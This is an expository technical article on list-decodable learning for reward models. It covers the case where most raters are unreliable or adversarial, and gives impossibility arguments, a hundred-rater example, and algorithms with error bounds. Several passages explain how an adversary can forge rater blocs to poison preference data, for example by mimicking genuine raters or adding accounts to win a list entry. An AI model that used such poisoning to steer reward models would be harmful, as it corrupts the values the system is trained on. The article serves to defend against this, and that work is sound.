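# Keeping several candidate value models when the genuine supervisor cannot be identified

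## Why mostly untrusted judgments cannot yield one guaranteed answer

A value model is a learned function that scores options by how much some person or group would want them. Developers of language models call it a reward model and train the language model to write answers that it scores highly. The genuine supervisor is the person or group whose values the function should capture. Supervisors rarely write scores down, so an algorithm infers them from the choices of raters, people who mark the better of two answers to the same question.

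Inferring a single value model from raters' judgments goes wrong when most of the raters do not speak for the supervisor. Some click at random, some have a product to promote, and some sincerely want something else. Once the share of such raters is large enough, no algorithm can guarantee that it will return the supervisor's values, however much data it has. Under the right conditions, an algorithm can still guarantee a short list of value models, at least one of which is nearly correct. The study of this approach is called list-decodable learning.

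### How comparisons become a value model

The usual recipe rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, and $r$ for the value model. The probability that a rater picks $y_1$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A score gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. To fit the model, the algorithm searches for the $r$ that makes the observed choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if $r$ is a weighted sum of features of the answer, the fit is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The features come from the language model (4,096 numbers per answer for LLaMA 7B). Only differences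 in score matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this fitting objective as the most common one for reward models.

The formula uses one $r$ for all raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that this assumes every annotator weighs the same underlying utilities, each with a personal bias, and that the formula follows only if those biases have a particular distribution across the population. Disagreement is therefore treated as variation around a shared value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two common adjustments. One multiplies the scores by a "rationality coefficient", which is near zero for a rater who answers at random. The other assumes that a tenth of all answers are random.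 Both allow for careless raters but keep the shared $r$. The survey also notes that the framework does not specify whose preferences the system should follow, and that developers who face disagreement more often model the group's mean than each rater separately.

### The genuine fraction and the adversary

Call the share of raters who reflect the genuine supervisor the genuine fraction, $\alpha$. About the other $1-\alpha$ the theory assumes nothing whatever.

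*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies this problem in crowdsourcing, where an unknown set of $\alpha n$ out of $n$ workers rate items reliably. The rest may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. Its motivating examples are students who inflate one another's grades and firms that fake good reviews of their own products and bad reviews of their rivals'. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) allows a stronger adversary, who can inspect the genuine data and compute without limit before choosing the bad points.

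Few real pools of raters contain a mastermind like that. Assuming one is still useful, because a guarantee that holds against a mastermind also holds against every milder failing, such as boredom, bias or a misread instruction, and against honest disagreement. The impossibility argument below doesn't depend on malice, because people who sincerely hold different values can produce exactly the same data as a group of forgers.

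### The symmetry argument

Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be two value models so far apart that no single function lies within the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ of both. The argument compares two situations.

In the first situation, $r_A$ belongs to the genuine supervisor, and the $\alpha n$ genuine raters answer according to it. The adversary has another $\alpha n$ raters answer as supporters of $r_B$ would, including their random errors, and has any remaining raters answer at random. In the second situation, $r_B$ belongs to the genuine supervisor, and the adversary has $\alpha n$ raters imitate supporters of $r_A$. The adversary has enough raters to do this whenever $\alpha$ is at most 1/2.

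Both situations generate data with the same distribution. The learner has only the data, so it returns something close to $r_A$ with the same probability $p$ in both, and something close to $r_B$ with the same probability $q$ in both. No answer is close to both, so $p + q \le 1$. The learner succeeds with probability $p$ in the first situation and $q$ in the second, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. This holds for any algorithm and any number of raters or comparisons per rater, even if the learner knows which judgments came from the same rater.

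The argument above uses the same construction as earlier published arguments, with value models in place of means and ratings. For $\alpha = 1/2$, *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) lets the fake data be a copy of the real data with its mean shifted a long way. Steinhardt and colleagues let the dishonest raters copy the honest raters' ratings with the items shuffled.

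The argument extends to more blocs. Suppose $1/\alpha$ is a whole number $k$, and $k$ blocs of equal size each answer consistently according to their own value model, with the $k$ models all far apart. The data would look the same whichever bloc was genuine. A list with $m$ entries can come close to at most $m$ of the $k$ models, so the success probabilities over the $k$ situations add up to at most $m$, and in the worst situation the list succeeds with probability at most $m/k$. A guarantee therefore needs at least $k$ entries. Diakonikolas and colleagues make the same observation about bell-shaped clusters of points, and they give a list length proportional to $1/\alpha$ as the best possible. Steinhardt and colleagues offer an intuition, in terms of raters, for why the list need not be much longer. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of size $\alpha n$ fit into a population of $n$.

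When the genuine fraction $\alpha$ exceeds one half, the symmetry breaks because the adversary controls too few raters to forge a copy as large as the genuine group. For estimating the mean of a distribution with bounded spread, Charikar and colleagues prove that a single answer suffices once $\alpha$ reaches 0.51. An ordinary fit to the pooled judgments can still fail with a genuine majority. Suppose 51 of 100 raters are genuine and pick the right answer nine times in ten, while the other 49 always pick the wrong one. The right answer then gets about 46% of the votes, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of them ranks the wrong answer higher.

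A two-bloc version of the symmetry appears in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated robots from several experts' comparisons. The learner fits one shared reward and gives each expert a trust weight that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight is meant to end up positive for a reliable expert, near zero for a noisy one and negative for one who answers backwards. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust weight leaves each product unchanged, so the fit is exactly as good, but the robot learns to do the opposite of the task. The comparisons cannot determine which sign is right without a further condition, so the paper assumes that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. Under that condition, the learner found the right sign in about 99% of the synthetic settings.

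The proof leaves open the possibility of deciding between $r_A$ and $r_B$ with information from outside the pool of ratings. It assumes that the supervisor might equally well hold either one. If the designer knows beforehand that no supervisor of theirs could want $r_B$, the forged bloc fails. A few judgments known to come from the genuine supervisor would also defeat it.

### A hundred raters

Suppose 100 raters compare three styles of answer to medical questions: frank, cautious and brief. Thirty of them are genuine, so $\alpha = 0.3$. Sixty more form two rival blocs of thirty, and the last ten answer at random. The three blocs, in an order that reveals nothing about which is genuine, rank the styles as follows:

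- Bloc 1: frank, then cautious, then brief
- Bloc 2: cautious, then brief, then frank
- Bloc 3: brief, then frank, then cautious

If every rater judges every pair and the blocs make no slips, the expected votes come out like this.

| Comparison | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Random raters | Votes for the first-named style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank against cautious | 30 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 65 |
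| Cautious against brief | 30 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 65 |
| Brief against frank | 0 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 65 |

The majority preferences form a cycle. Each style wins one contest by 65 votes to 35 and loses the other by the same margin, so a single Bradley–Terry model fits best when it gives all three the same score, even though ninety of the hundred raters have a definite ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption. Here, though, every individual in the three blocs is consistent, and the cycle comes from pooling their votes.

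A learner that tracks who made each judgment can do better. It can separate the three groups of thirty and fit a value model to each. But it cannot tell which group is genuine, because replacing frank with cautious, cautious with brief, and brief with frank throughout makes the groups change places but leaves the table unchanged. In the worst case, a single answer is right with probability at most 1/3, and a list of two contains the right answer with probability at most 2/3. Only a list of three is certain to contain it.

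The raters' identities matter here. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that when raters have different hidden types, pairwise comparisons alone do not determine the mix of types, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In the example, a rater who has judged all three pairs has in effect supplied such a ranking. Without the raters' names, only the three 65s remain, and a hundred identical but inconsistent raters could also have produced those.

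The ten random raters are too few to make a fourth bloc of thirty, so they add nothing to the list, but they can still distort a pooled dataset. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An adversary who controls the ten can do more by having them all join Bloc 2 than by having them answer at random. Bloc 2 then grows to forty and a rule that trusts the largest bloc picks a forged one, so size beyond $\alpha n$ is no evidence that a bloc is genuine.

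The learner also needs a source for the figure 0.3, or at least for a safe lower bound on it. If the only genuine raters were a coherent group of ten, the guarantee for a list built with $\alpha = 0.3$ would not cover them.

### The definition and where it came from

Charikar and colleagues define the weaker goal. They call a learning problem $(m, \varepsilon)$ list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most $m$ answers and guarantee that at least one is accurate to within error $\varepsilon$.

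The definition needs the cap $m$ to stop the algorithm from listing every conceivable answer, and it needs $\varepsilon$ to define "accurate". With $m = 1$ it reduces to ordinary robust learning. The algorithm does not have to identify the accurate entry, and by the symmetry argument it often could not. The definition is motivated by the hope that symmetries of this kind might be the only real obstacle, in which case a list of about $1/\alpha$ entries, or at worst some fixed power of $1/\alpha$, would be enough.

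The definition covers estimation problems in general, so applying it to value models requires deciding what counts as error. For a value model that is a weighted sum of features, the error could be the distance between the learned and the true weights, ignoring any direction that never affects a score difference, or the share of answer pairs that the learned model puts in the wrong order. In the example with three blocs, a list of two fails on either measure once $\varepsilon$ is less than half the smallest distance between the blocs' models.

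The idea is about sixty years older than this definition and comes from communications engineering. Elias (1957), in *List Decoding for Noisy Channels*, considered a channel that flips transmitted digits at random. An ordinary receiver names the single most probable message. Elias let the receiver name $L$ messages and counted an error only if the true one was missing. In the paper's small example, there are four possible messages, each coded as three binary digits. The sender transmits message 2 as 011, noise flips the middle digit, and the receiver gets 001 and lists messages 1, 2 and 3. This counts as a success because message 2 is on the list. However, the more messages the receiver cannot rule out, the less information the list conveys. Narrowing four messages to three conveys only about 0.14 bits per transmitted digit. Elias credits J. M. Wozencraft with independently discovering the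 first of the paper's two theorems. Coding theorists later applied the method to worst-case errors, where a decoder that may return a list can cope with more corruption than one that must return a single message.

Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought this idea into machine learning in 2008, in work set out in full in *Clustering via Similarity Functions*. They studied how to sort items into groups, with no adversary involved. For example, a collection might contain documents on tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI. Two documents on the same topic have similarity 1, two on different sports or on the two computing topics have similarity 1/2, and all other pairs have 0. Even someone who knows that the right answer has three groups cannot tell whether to merge the two sports or the two computing topics. Both groupings fit the similarities equally well, so the algorithm returns a short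 list of groupings and leaves the choice to the user.

In *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020) trace a line of research from Elias and Wozencraft through this clustering work to *Learning from Untrusted Data*. In each case, they note, the data do not determine the answer. Charikar and colleagues added the setting that matters for untrusted raters, in which genuine data are the minority and the rest are arbitrary. They say the earlier clustering bounds tolerated only a small fraction of adversarial points and gave lists that grew very long in high dimensions.

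### Impostors or principals

So far, one bloc has been genuine and the others forged. In that case, only one value model on the list should be obeyed, and the remaining task is to eliminate the others. Compromise is a mistake because averaging the three value models in the example would give the forgers two thirds of the influence.

Suppose instead that the frank bloc consists of patients, the cautious bloc of doctors and the brief bloc of the staff who run the clinic. Each bloc is then a principal, a group with a legitimate claim to direct the system, and no entry in the list is false. Removing one would deny that group its say, and a compromise may be appropriate.

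The same mathematics applies when the data come from several populations. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that any one of them can be treated as the genuine source, so the guarantee covers each population that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and the list must contain a good approximation to every one of these. Balcan and colleagues described a similar use, called exploratory clustering, in which the user wants the list to include every interesting grouping, not just a single correct one.

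The harm done by each kind of mistake changes. A negative trust weight, as in the robot experiments of Hosseini and colleagues, is a clever way to extract information from a saboteur. Applied to a principal in the minority, it turns each sincere objection into a vote for the thing objected to. $\alpha$ also becomes a threshold for representation. A group with ten raters in a hundred is sure of an entry only if the designer sets $\alpha$ at 0.1. The list may then need ten entries, and an adversary with ten accounts can secure one of them.

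The designer cannot tell from the ratings which case applies because, as in the proof, forged patients who answer like real ones produce the same data. Mixed cases, with two principals and one bloc of impostors, produce the same data too. Someone has to use other grounds, such as who the users are or who is accountable for the system, to decide who counts as a principal.

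## How a short list is extracted from mostly untrusted data

The procedure for building the list is the same whether the rival blocs are impostors or principals, and theorists understand it best for the problem of estimating a mean. Suppose every rater states how much weight they give to each of $d$ features of an answer, such as accuracy, warmth and brevity. Each rater is then a point in $d$-dimensional space. The genuine raters differ somewhat, so their points scatter around a mean $\mu$, which serves as the supervisor's value model. Everyone else may put their point anywhere. The theorems concern points in general, and applying them to raters in this way makes the problem easier than it is in practice, because real raters supply comparisons, from which weights are harder to recover.

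### False points near and far

Charikar and colleagues start from the intuition that false points close to the genuine ones can bias the answer only a little. Those far enough away to bias an average a lot also look different enough for an algorithm to split them off.

Suppose 100 raters each report a weight for a single feature, and only ten of them are genuine. The genuine raters' weights are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the other ninety all report 2, the overall average is about 1.8, a modest error. If they all report 50, the average is about 45, but the data form two obvious clumps, and a list with the centre of each clump contains a nearly correct answer.

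With many features, the clumps are much harder to see. If the genuine points have standard deviation $\sigma$ along every direction, a typical one lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from $\mu$, which is $64\sigma$ for 4,096 features. Ninety false raters could each stay within $64\sigma$ of $\mu$, so that none is unusually far out, and still move the average by more than $50\sigma$ if they all deviate in the same direction. So an algorithm has to judge each point in relation to the others.

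### Why a short list exists

Charikar and colleagues justify the short list with an argument that ignores computing time. Suppose there are 10,000 raters, 1,000 of them genuine. A group of at least 1,000 raters is stable if every subgroup of 50 or more has a mean within some distance $s$ of the whole group's mean. (In general the two sizes are $\alpha n$ and $\alpha^2 n/2$, where $n$ is the number of raters.) They assume the genuine group is stable.

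The next step is to collect stable groups one at a time, accepting a new one only if it shares at most 50 members with each group already collected. The collection can't reach twenty groups. Twenty groups of 1,000 would have 20,000 memberships, and overlaps between the 190 pairs of groups could account for at most $190 \times 50 = 9{,}500$ of them. That would require at least 10,500 distinct raters, but the pool has only 10,000. The general limit is $2/\alpha$ groups.

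When the search ends, the collection contains either the genuine group or a group that shares more than 50 raters with it. In the second case, the mean of the shared raters is within $s$ of both the genuine group's mean and the collected group's mean, so those two means are at most $2s$ apart. Even if most of the collected group are impostors, its stability means they must agree closely with the genuine raters in it.

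The drawback is that there are far too many ways to choose 1,000 raters out of 10,000 to search them all, and checking even one group for stability means looking at a huge number of subgroups. The practical algorithm replaces this search with an optimisation problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time.

### The algorithm

**A separate parameter for each rater.** Each rater $i$ has a loss function $f_i(w)$, which measures how badly a candidate $w$ fits that rater's data. For mean estimation, the loss can be half the squared distance to the rater's point $x_i$, $\tfrac12\|w - x_i\|^2$. The ordinary average minimizes the total of these losses, but a single distant point can move it arbitrarily far. Charikar and colleagues therefore give each rater a separate parameter $w_i$.

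**An ellipse that ties the parameters together.** Left alone, every $w_i$ would settle on its own $x_i$ and the algorithm would learn nothing. It therefore has to fit all the parameters inside one ellipse, and it pays for the ellipse's size:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_n,\,Y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i f_i(w_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(Y) \quad \text{subject to } w_i w_i^\top \preceq Y \text{ for every } i$$

The matrix $Y$ describes an ellipse centred on the origin. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(Y)$ is the sum of the squares of the ellipse's half-axes. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on $\mathrm{tr}(Y)$, and the weights $c_i$ all start at 1.

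Lengthening an axis adds the same penalty whether one rater needs it or a thousand do, so the ellipse mostly extends towards large blocs. Its long axes therefore tend to represent the means of all the stable groups at once. False raters can now influence the genuine raters' parameters only by changing the shape of the ellipse.

One rater can still stretch the ellipse, for example by placing a point absurdly far away, so the algorithm down-weights raters who distort it. For each rater $i$, it finds the best fit to $f_i$ among averages that spread their weight over at least $\alpha n/2$ raters' parameters, which is 500 raters in the example. Let $z_i$ be rater $i$'s extra loss under that average. This loss tends to be small for a genuine rater, who has 999 like-minded colleagues, but it is large for a lone extremist. A forged bloc of 1,000 passes the test as easily as the genuine one, as it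 should, because the pooled data cannot distinguish the two.

The algorithm then multiplies each weight $c_i$ by $1 - z_i/z_{\max}$, which removes all the weight from the rater with the largest $z_i$, and solves the problem again. It stops once the trace is at most $6r^2/\alpha$, where $r$ is the radius of a ball known in advance to contain the answer. The proof shows that, while the trace is above this limit, at most a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the weight removed in each round comes from genuine raters, or 5% when $\alpha = 0.1$. Even if the algorithm removed nearly all of the 10,000 raters' combined weight, the 1,000 genuine raters would keep at least half of theirs.

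The result is an ellipse that contains a nearly correct answer and is far smaller than the original ball. In 4,096 dimensions, the ball reaches the full radius $r$ along 4,096 perpendicular directions, while the ellipse can do so along at most 60 when $\alpha = 0.1$.

**Clustering and repetition.** The error at this stage still depends on $r$. For mean estimation, the squared distance from $\mu$ is of order $\sigma r/\sqrt{\alpha}$. If the designer knows only that the answer lies within $1{,}000\sigma$, the distance is about $56\sigma$, ignoring constants. Using $56\sigma$ as the new radius reduces it to about $13\sigma$, and a third pass reduces it to about $6.5\sigma$. Repetition therefore helps only if the algorithm can confine each new run to a small region that contains the genuine raters' parameters.

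The algorithm finds such regions by randomly partitioning the parameters into clusters. It picks a rater, groups every parameter within a randomly chosen radius of that rater's into a cluster, removes the cluster, and repeats this until no parameters are left. Because the radius is random, the genuine cluster stays in one piece with probability at least 7/8. The algorithm makes many such partitions and solves the ellipse problem again inside every cluster. Each rater gets a new parameter from each partition, and the algorithm keeps one that is close to at least half of the others. Since most partitions leave the genuine cluster whole, this selection gives nearly all genuine raters a parameter closer to $\mu$. The algorithm then halves the radius and starts the next round.

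When the radius cannot shrink any further, the algorithm picks centres that each have enough parameters nearby, counting no parameter twice, and returns these centres as the list.

### The guarantee

The main theorem of Charikar and colleagues covers any strongly convex losses, meaning that every $f_i$ curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\kappa$. Half the squared distance has $\kappa = 1$. The logistic loss used to fit comparisons is not strongly convex in general.

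Let $G$ be the set of genuine raters, $\bar f$ the average loss over the population they come from, and $w^*$ the parameter that minimises $\bar f$. The theorem measures disagreement among the genuine raters by

$$S = \max_{w}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{|G|}}\,\Big\|\big[\nabla f_i(w) - \nabla \bar f(w)\big]_{i \in G}\Big\|_{\mathrm{op}}$$

The gradient $\nabla f_i(w)$ gives the direction and strength with which rater $i$'s data push the parameter $w$. The formula puts each genuine rater's deviation from the average gradient in one column of a matrix. The operator norm of this matrix, divided by $\sqrt{|G|}$, is the root-mean-square size of the deviations along the direction where it is largest. For mean estimation with bell-shaped data, $S$ is close to $\sigma$. The adversary cannot change $S$, because it depends only on the genuine raters.

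The theorem also has a slack parameter $\eta$, which can be at most 1/2. (The paper calls it $\varepsilon$, but here that letter stands for the tolerated error.) The algorithm can produce $m$ candidates $\hat w_1, \dots, \hat w_m$ such that

$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{(1-\eta)\,\alpha} \right\rfloor \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{j}\ \|\hat w_j - w^*\| \le C\,\frac{S}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha\,\eta}}$$

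where $C$ is a fixed constant and log is the natural logarithm. The slack is the share of genuine raters whose parameters may go astray. Every centre on the list needs at least $(1-\eta)\alpha n$ parameters near it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta = 1/2$ and 10,000 raters, that is 500 each, so there is room for at most 20 candidates. Setting $\eta = 0.05$ cuts the list to ten, the fewest that the symmetry argument allows, but makes the error bound about 3.2 times larger.

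A corollary applies this to means. Suppose the genuine points have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and that $n$ is at least $d/\alpha$. Then, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $\alpha n$, the algorithm returns a list of order $1/\alpha$ candidate means $\hat\mu_j$ with

$$\min_j\ \|\hat\mu_j - \mu\| \le C\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ the square root is $\sqrt{3.0/0.1}$, so the error is about $5.5\sigma$ before multiplying by the constant. The constant may not be small, because one intermediate bound in the proof has a factor of 18.

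This error does not depend on $d$. By contrast, a crude method is to list the points of 44 randomly chosen raters. At least one of them is genuine with 99% probability, but that rater's point typically lies $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the mean. With 4,096 features, this distance is $64\sigma$, and the algorithm's guarantee is far better unless its constant is large. With three features, the distance is only $1.7\sigma$, and the crude list is better. The algorithm also requires $n \ge d/\alpha$, which means 40,960 raters for 4,096 features, enough to include one genuine rater per feature.

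### How much of the error is unavoidable

Charikar and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$, about $1.5\sigma$ for $\alpha = 0.1$ before constants. Suppose the entire pool of raters forms one bell curve. A slightly narrower bell curve, scaled down to a tenth of the mass, fits underneath it even if the two centres are some distance apart. The genuine tenth of the raters could be any of these smaller curves. No forged group stands apart from the rest to be removed, and in high dimensions there are too many possible centres to list. With the proof's constants and 11 equally variable dimensions, even with 1,024 candidates, all of them miss the true mean by $0.3\sigma$ or more at least half the time.

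This left a gap between $1/\sqrt\alpha$ and $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. Diakonikolas and colleagues closed it by showing that the best error an algorithm can guarantee depends on how often genuine raters hold extreme views. The table gives this error for a list of order $1/\alpha$, in units of $\sigma$ and ignoring constants.

| Condition on the genuine points | Best possible error | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
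|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | $\alpha^{-1/2}$ | 3.2 | 10 |
| Bounded fourth moments | $\alpha^{-1/4}$ | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Bell-shaped (Gaussian) | $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ | 1.5 | 2.1 |

This is because an adversary can build a convincing bloc around an unrepresentative part of the genuine group. If only the variance is bounded, a tenth of the genuine raters can be about $3.2\sigma$ from the mean, since $0.1 \times 3.2^2$ is about 1, which uses up the permitted variance. In a bell curve, the most extreme tenth averages only about $1.75\sigma$ from the mean. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues assumes only bounded variance, and its error is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)}$ of the best possible under that assumption. To do better, an algorithm has to assume more about the genuine raters and use that assumption.

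Diakonikolas and colleagues extract the list with a method they call a multifilter. When most data are genuine, an ordinary filter looks for a direction in which the points vary too much and discards those far from the median. When only a minority are genuine, this is unreliable because the median may lie in a cluster of forged points. A multifilter instead returns several subsets of the data, which may overlap, and guarantees that at least one is cleaner than the original. The algorithm then works on each subset in turn.

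However, checking the variance isn't enough to reach a small error. If a share $\alpha$ of the points is displaced by a distance $D$, it adds roughly $\alpha D^2$ to the variance in that direction. With $\sigma = 1$, a displacement of $1/\sqrt\alpha$ adds only 1, which is easy to miss. Higher powers give distant points more weight, so a displacement of $D$ adds roughly $\alpha D^{2t}$ to the average of the $2t$-th power, which is easy to notice once $D$ is well above $\alpha^{-1/(2t)}$. The algorithm therefore searches for polynomials of degree $t$ that vary more than they should, and for Gaussian data its error is of order $\alpha^{-1/(2t)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

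With $\alpha = 0.01$, going from $t = 1$ to $t = 2$ lowers this figure from 10 to 3.2 but requires more computation. The algorithm works with matrices that have about $d^t$ rows, which is nearly 17 million for 4,096 features and $t = 2$. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that this kind of increase in computation is hard to avoid. They prove a lower bound for "statistical query" algorithms, a broad class that uses the data only through estimated averages.

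### Small groups and an unknown genuine fraction

The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues works for any $\alpha$ at or below the true fraction, but a low value lengthens the list and weakens the error bound for everyone. If several principals share the system, setting $\alpha$ low enough to include the smallest group worsens the estimates for the largest group.

*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) removes most of this penalty. The data contain $k$ genuine groups of different sizes and a share $b$ of outliers, which may outnumber the smaller groups. The algorithm is given only a lower bound, $w_{\text{low}}$, on the size of the groups it must find. If the groups' means are far enough apart, it returns a list of length $k + O(b/w_{\text{low}})$. When the groups are Gaussian, the error for a group with share $w_i$ is of order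 $\sqrt{\log((b + w_i)/w_i)}$. The extra $b/w_{\text{low}}$ entries are necessary because outliers can imitate that many groups of size $w_{\text{low}}$.

One of the paper's simulations has seven groups in 100 dimensions, with shares from 0.3 down to 0.02, and 12% outliers. Ignoring constants, ordinary list-decodable learning with $\alpha = 0.02$ needs a list of 50 and has an error of about 2.0 for every group. The new formula gives a list of $7 + 6 = 13$, with errors of about 0.6 for the largest group and 1.4 for the smallest. Ordinary list-decodable learning does worse because it treats the other six groups as outliers when estimating any one group.

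The algorithm first makes a rough list of candidates and draws two balls around each, one with three times the radius of the other. If the larger ball holds at most twice as many points as the smaller one, the cluster has a reasonably clean edge, so the algorithm saves the points in the larger ball as a separate dataset and deletes those in the smaller ball from the pool. This leaves each group in a dataset with few members of other groups.

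The fraction of each dataset that is genuine is still unknown, and Dmitriev and colleagues point out that no method can estimate it from the data, since a forged cluster can be any size. Their algorithm therefore runs a standard list-decoder for many possible fractions and pools the resulting candidates. It then discards each candidate with fewer nearby points than its assumed fraction requires, and removes near-duplicates.

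In the simulations, the method did as well as or better than common clustering programs, and much better than ordinary list-decodable learning. As the researchers lowered $w_{\text{low}}$ further below one group's 20% share, the method's error for that group stayed roughly constant, while the error of ordinary list-decodable learning grew. All the data were synthetic, so how real populations of raters would behave is an open question.

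The condition that the groups be far apart may not hold for principals, who may agree on most things. If two groups lie close together, the algorithm can still give each an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/w_i)}$, but the list grows back to order $1/w_{\text{low}}$. An adversary can also cause this deliberately. Charikar and colleagues note that if a forged cluster sits right beside a real one, the algorithm must either merge the two or risk splitting the real one. One principal may then have several entries on the list, so counting the entries does not give the number of principals.

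### Longer lists for smaller errors

Even the best list with on the order of $1/\alpha$ entries leaves an error larger than the spread of the genuine raters. A longer list might reduce the error to any chosen $\varepsilon$, but the obvious way to build one, placing a fine grid of candidates around each entry, fails in high dimensions because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension.

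Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that the dimension need not matter. For Gaussian points with the same known spread in every direction, there is a list of length

$$L = \exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

with at least one entry within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean, where $\varepsilon$ is in units of $\sigma$. They also proved a lower bound of the same form, so apart from the constant in the exponent, no algorithm can do better.

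For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the exponent is $5.3/0.25$, or about 21.2. Since $e^{21.2}$ is about 1.6 billion, the list is no longer short. The table shows how the length changes if the constant in the exponent is 1.

| Error $\varepsilon$, in units of $\sigma$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 330 | 1.6 billion |
| 0.25 | 12 billion | about $7 \times 10^{36}$ |

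These figures are only a guide to how fast the list grows, because the exponent is multiplied by an unknown constant. A constant of 2 would square every entry. Halving the error always quadruples the exponent. The fraction of genuine raters also has a large effect. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, raising it from 10% to 30% shrinks the list from over a billion to a few hundred. When $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$, the formula equals $1/\alpha$, which is consistent with the short lists in the earlier results.

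Earlier proofs could not guarantee small errors because, like the argument about stable groups, they relied on a group's overlap with the genuine one to show that the two means were close. But if the overlap is only a share $\alpha$ of the genuine raters, those members may be the most extreme ones, and their mean can be far from the mean of all the genuine raters.

Chen and colleagues count the possible means directly. A candidate mean is consistent if a bell curve around it, scaled down to a share $\alpha$ of the data, fits under the observed distribution everywhere. Given enough data, the true mean is always consistent. For $\alpha = 0.1$, there can be at most 20 consistent means that are all far apart. If every location in the space is assigned to its nearest candidate, at least half of each candidate's bell curve falls in its own region, so each region must contain at least $0.1 \times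 1/2 = 5\%$ of the data. More than 20 regions would therefore need more than 100% of the data.

When the candidates are closer together, their bell curves overlap and less than half of each one stays in its own region. The hard part of the proof is showing that the total still grows as candidates are added, provided that every pair is at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The total cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, so the number of candidates is limited.

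The paper also gives an algorithm that builds such a list. It first finds a low-dimensional slice of the space that nearly contains the true mean, then tries a fine grid of points within the slice. For fixed $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, its running time is polynomial in the dimension, but the part that depends on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ can be enormous. The number of data points it needs includes a term $\exp(L)$, and the running time includes an exponential of an exponential of roughly $\log L$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $L$ is over a billion, so nobody could run the algorithm.

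## When comparisons do not allow a short list

The guarantees for means assume that every rater states a weight for each feature, so each rater's data are already a rough estimate of the value model. A comparison between two answers reveals much less, because it gives only a single yes or no about $d$ unknown weights. If each rater makes only one comparison, or if the dataset omits the raters' names, there may be no short list, even with unlimited data and computing power. Recording which judgments came from the same rater restores the short list.

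### An error bound that a blank value model already meets

Let $x$ be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let $y$ be $+1$ if the rater picks the first answer and $-1$ if the rater picks the second. For a value model that is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula means minimizing the average of

$$f(w) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\right)$$

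Statisticians call this the logistic loss. The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues covers every convex loss, including this one. It guarantees a small ellipse containing some $w$ whose average loss on genuine data is within about $Sr/\sqrt\alpha$ of the minimum, where $S$ is the genuine raters' disagreement and $r$ is the starting radius, as before. For classification with bell-shaped features, $S$ and $r$ are both of order 1, so the bound is of order $1/\sqrt\alpha$, or about 3.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$.

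Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every comparison. Since loss cannot be negative, a value model that is indifferent between all answers is already within 0.69 of the best one. A bound of 3.2 is therefore uninformative, and Charikar and colleagues call it "essentially vacuous". Ignoring constants, the bound would be too weak even if every rater were genuine.

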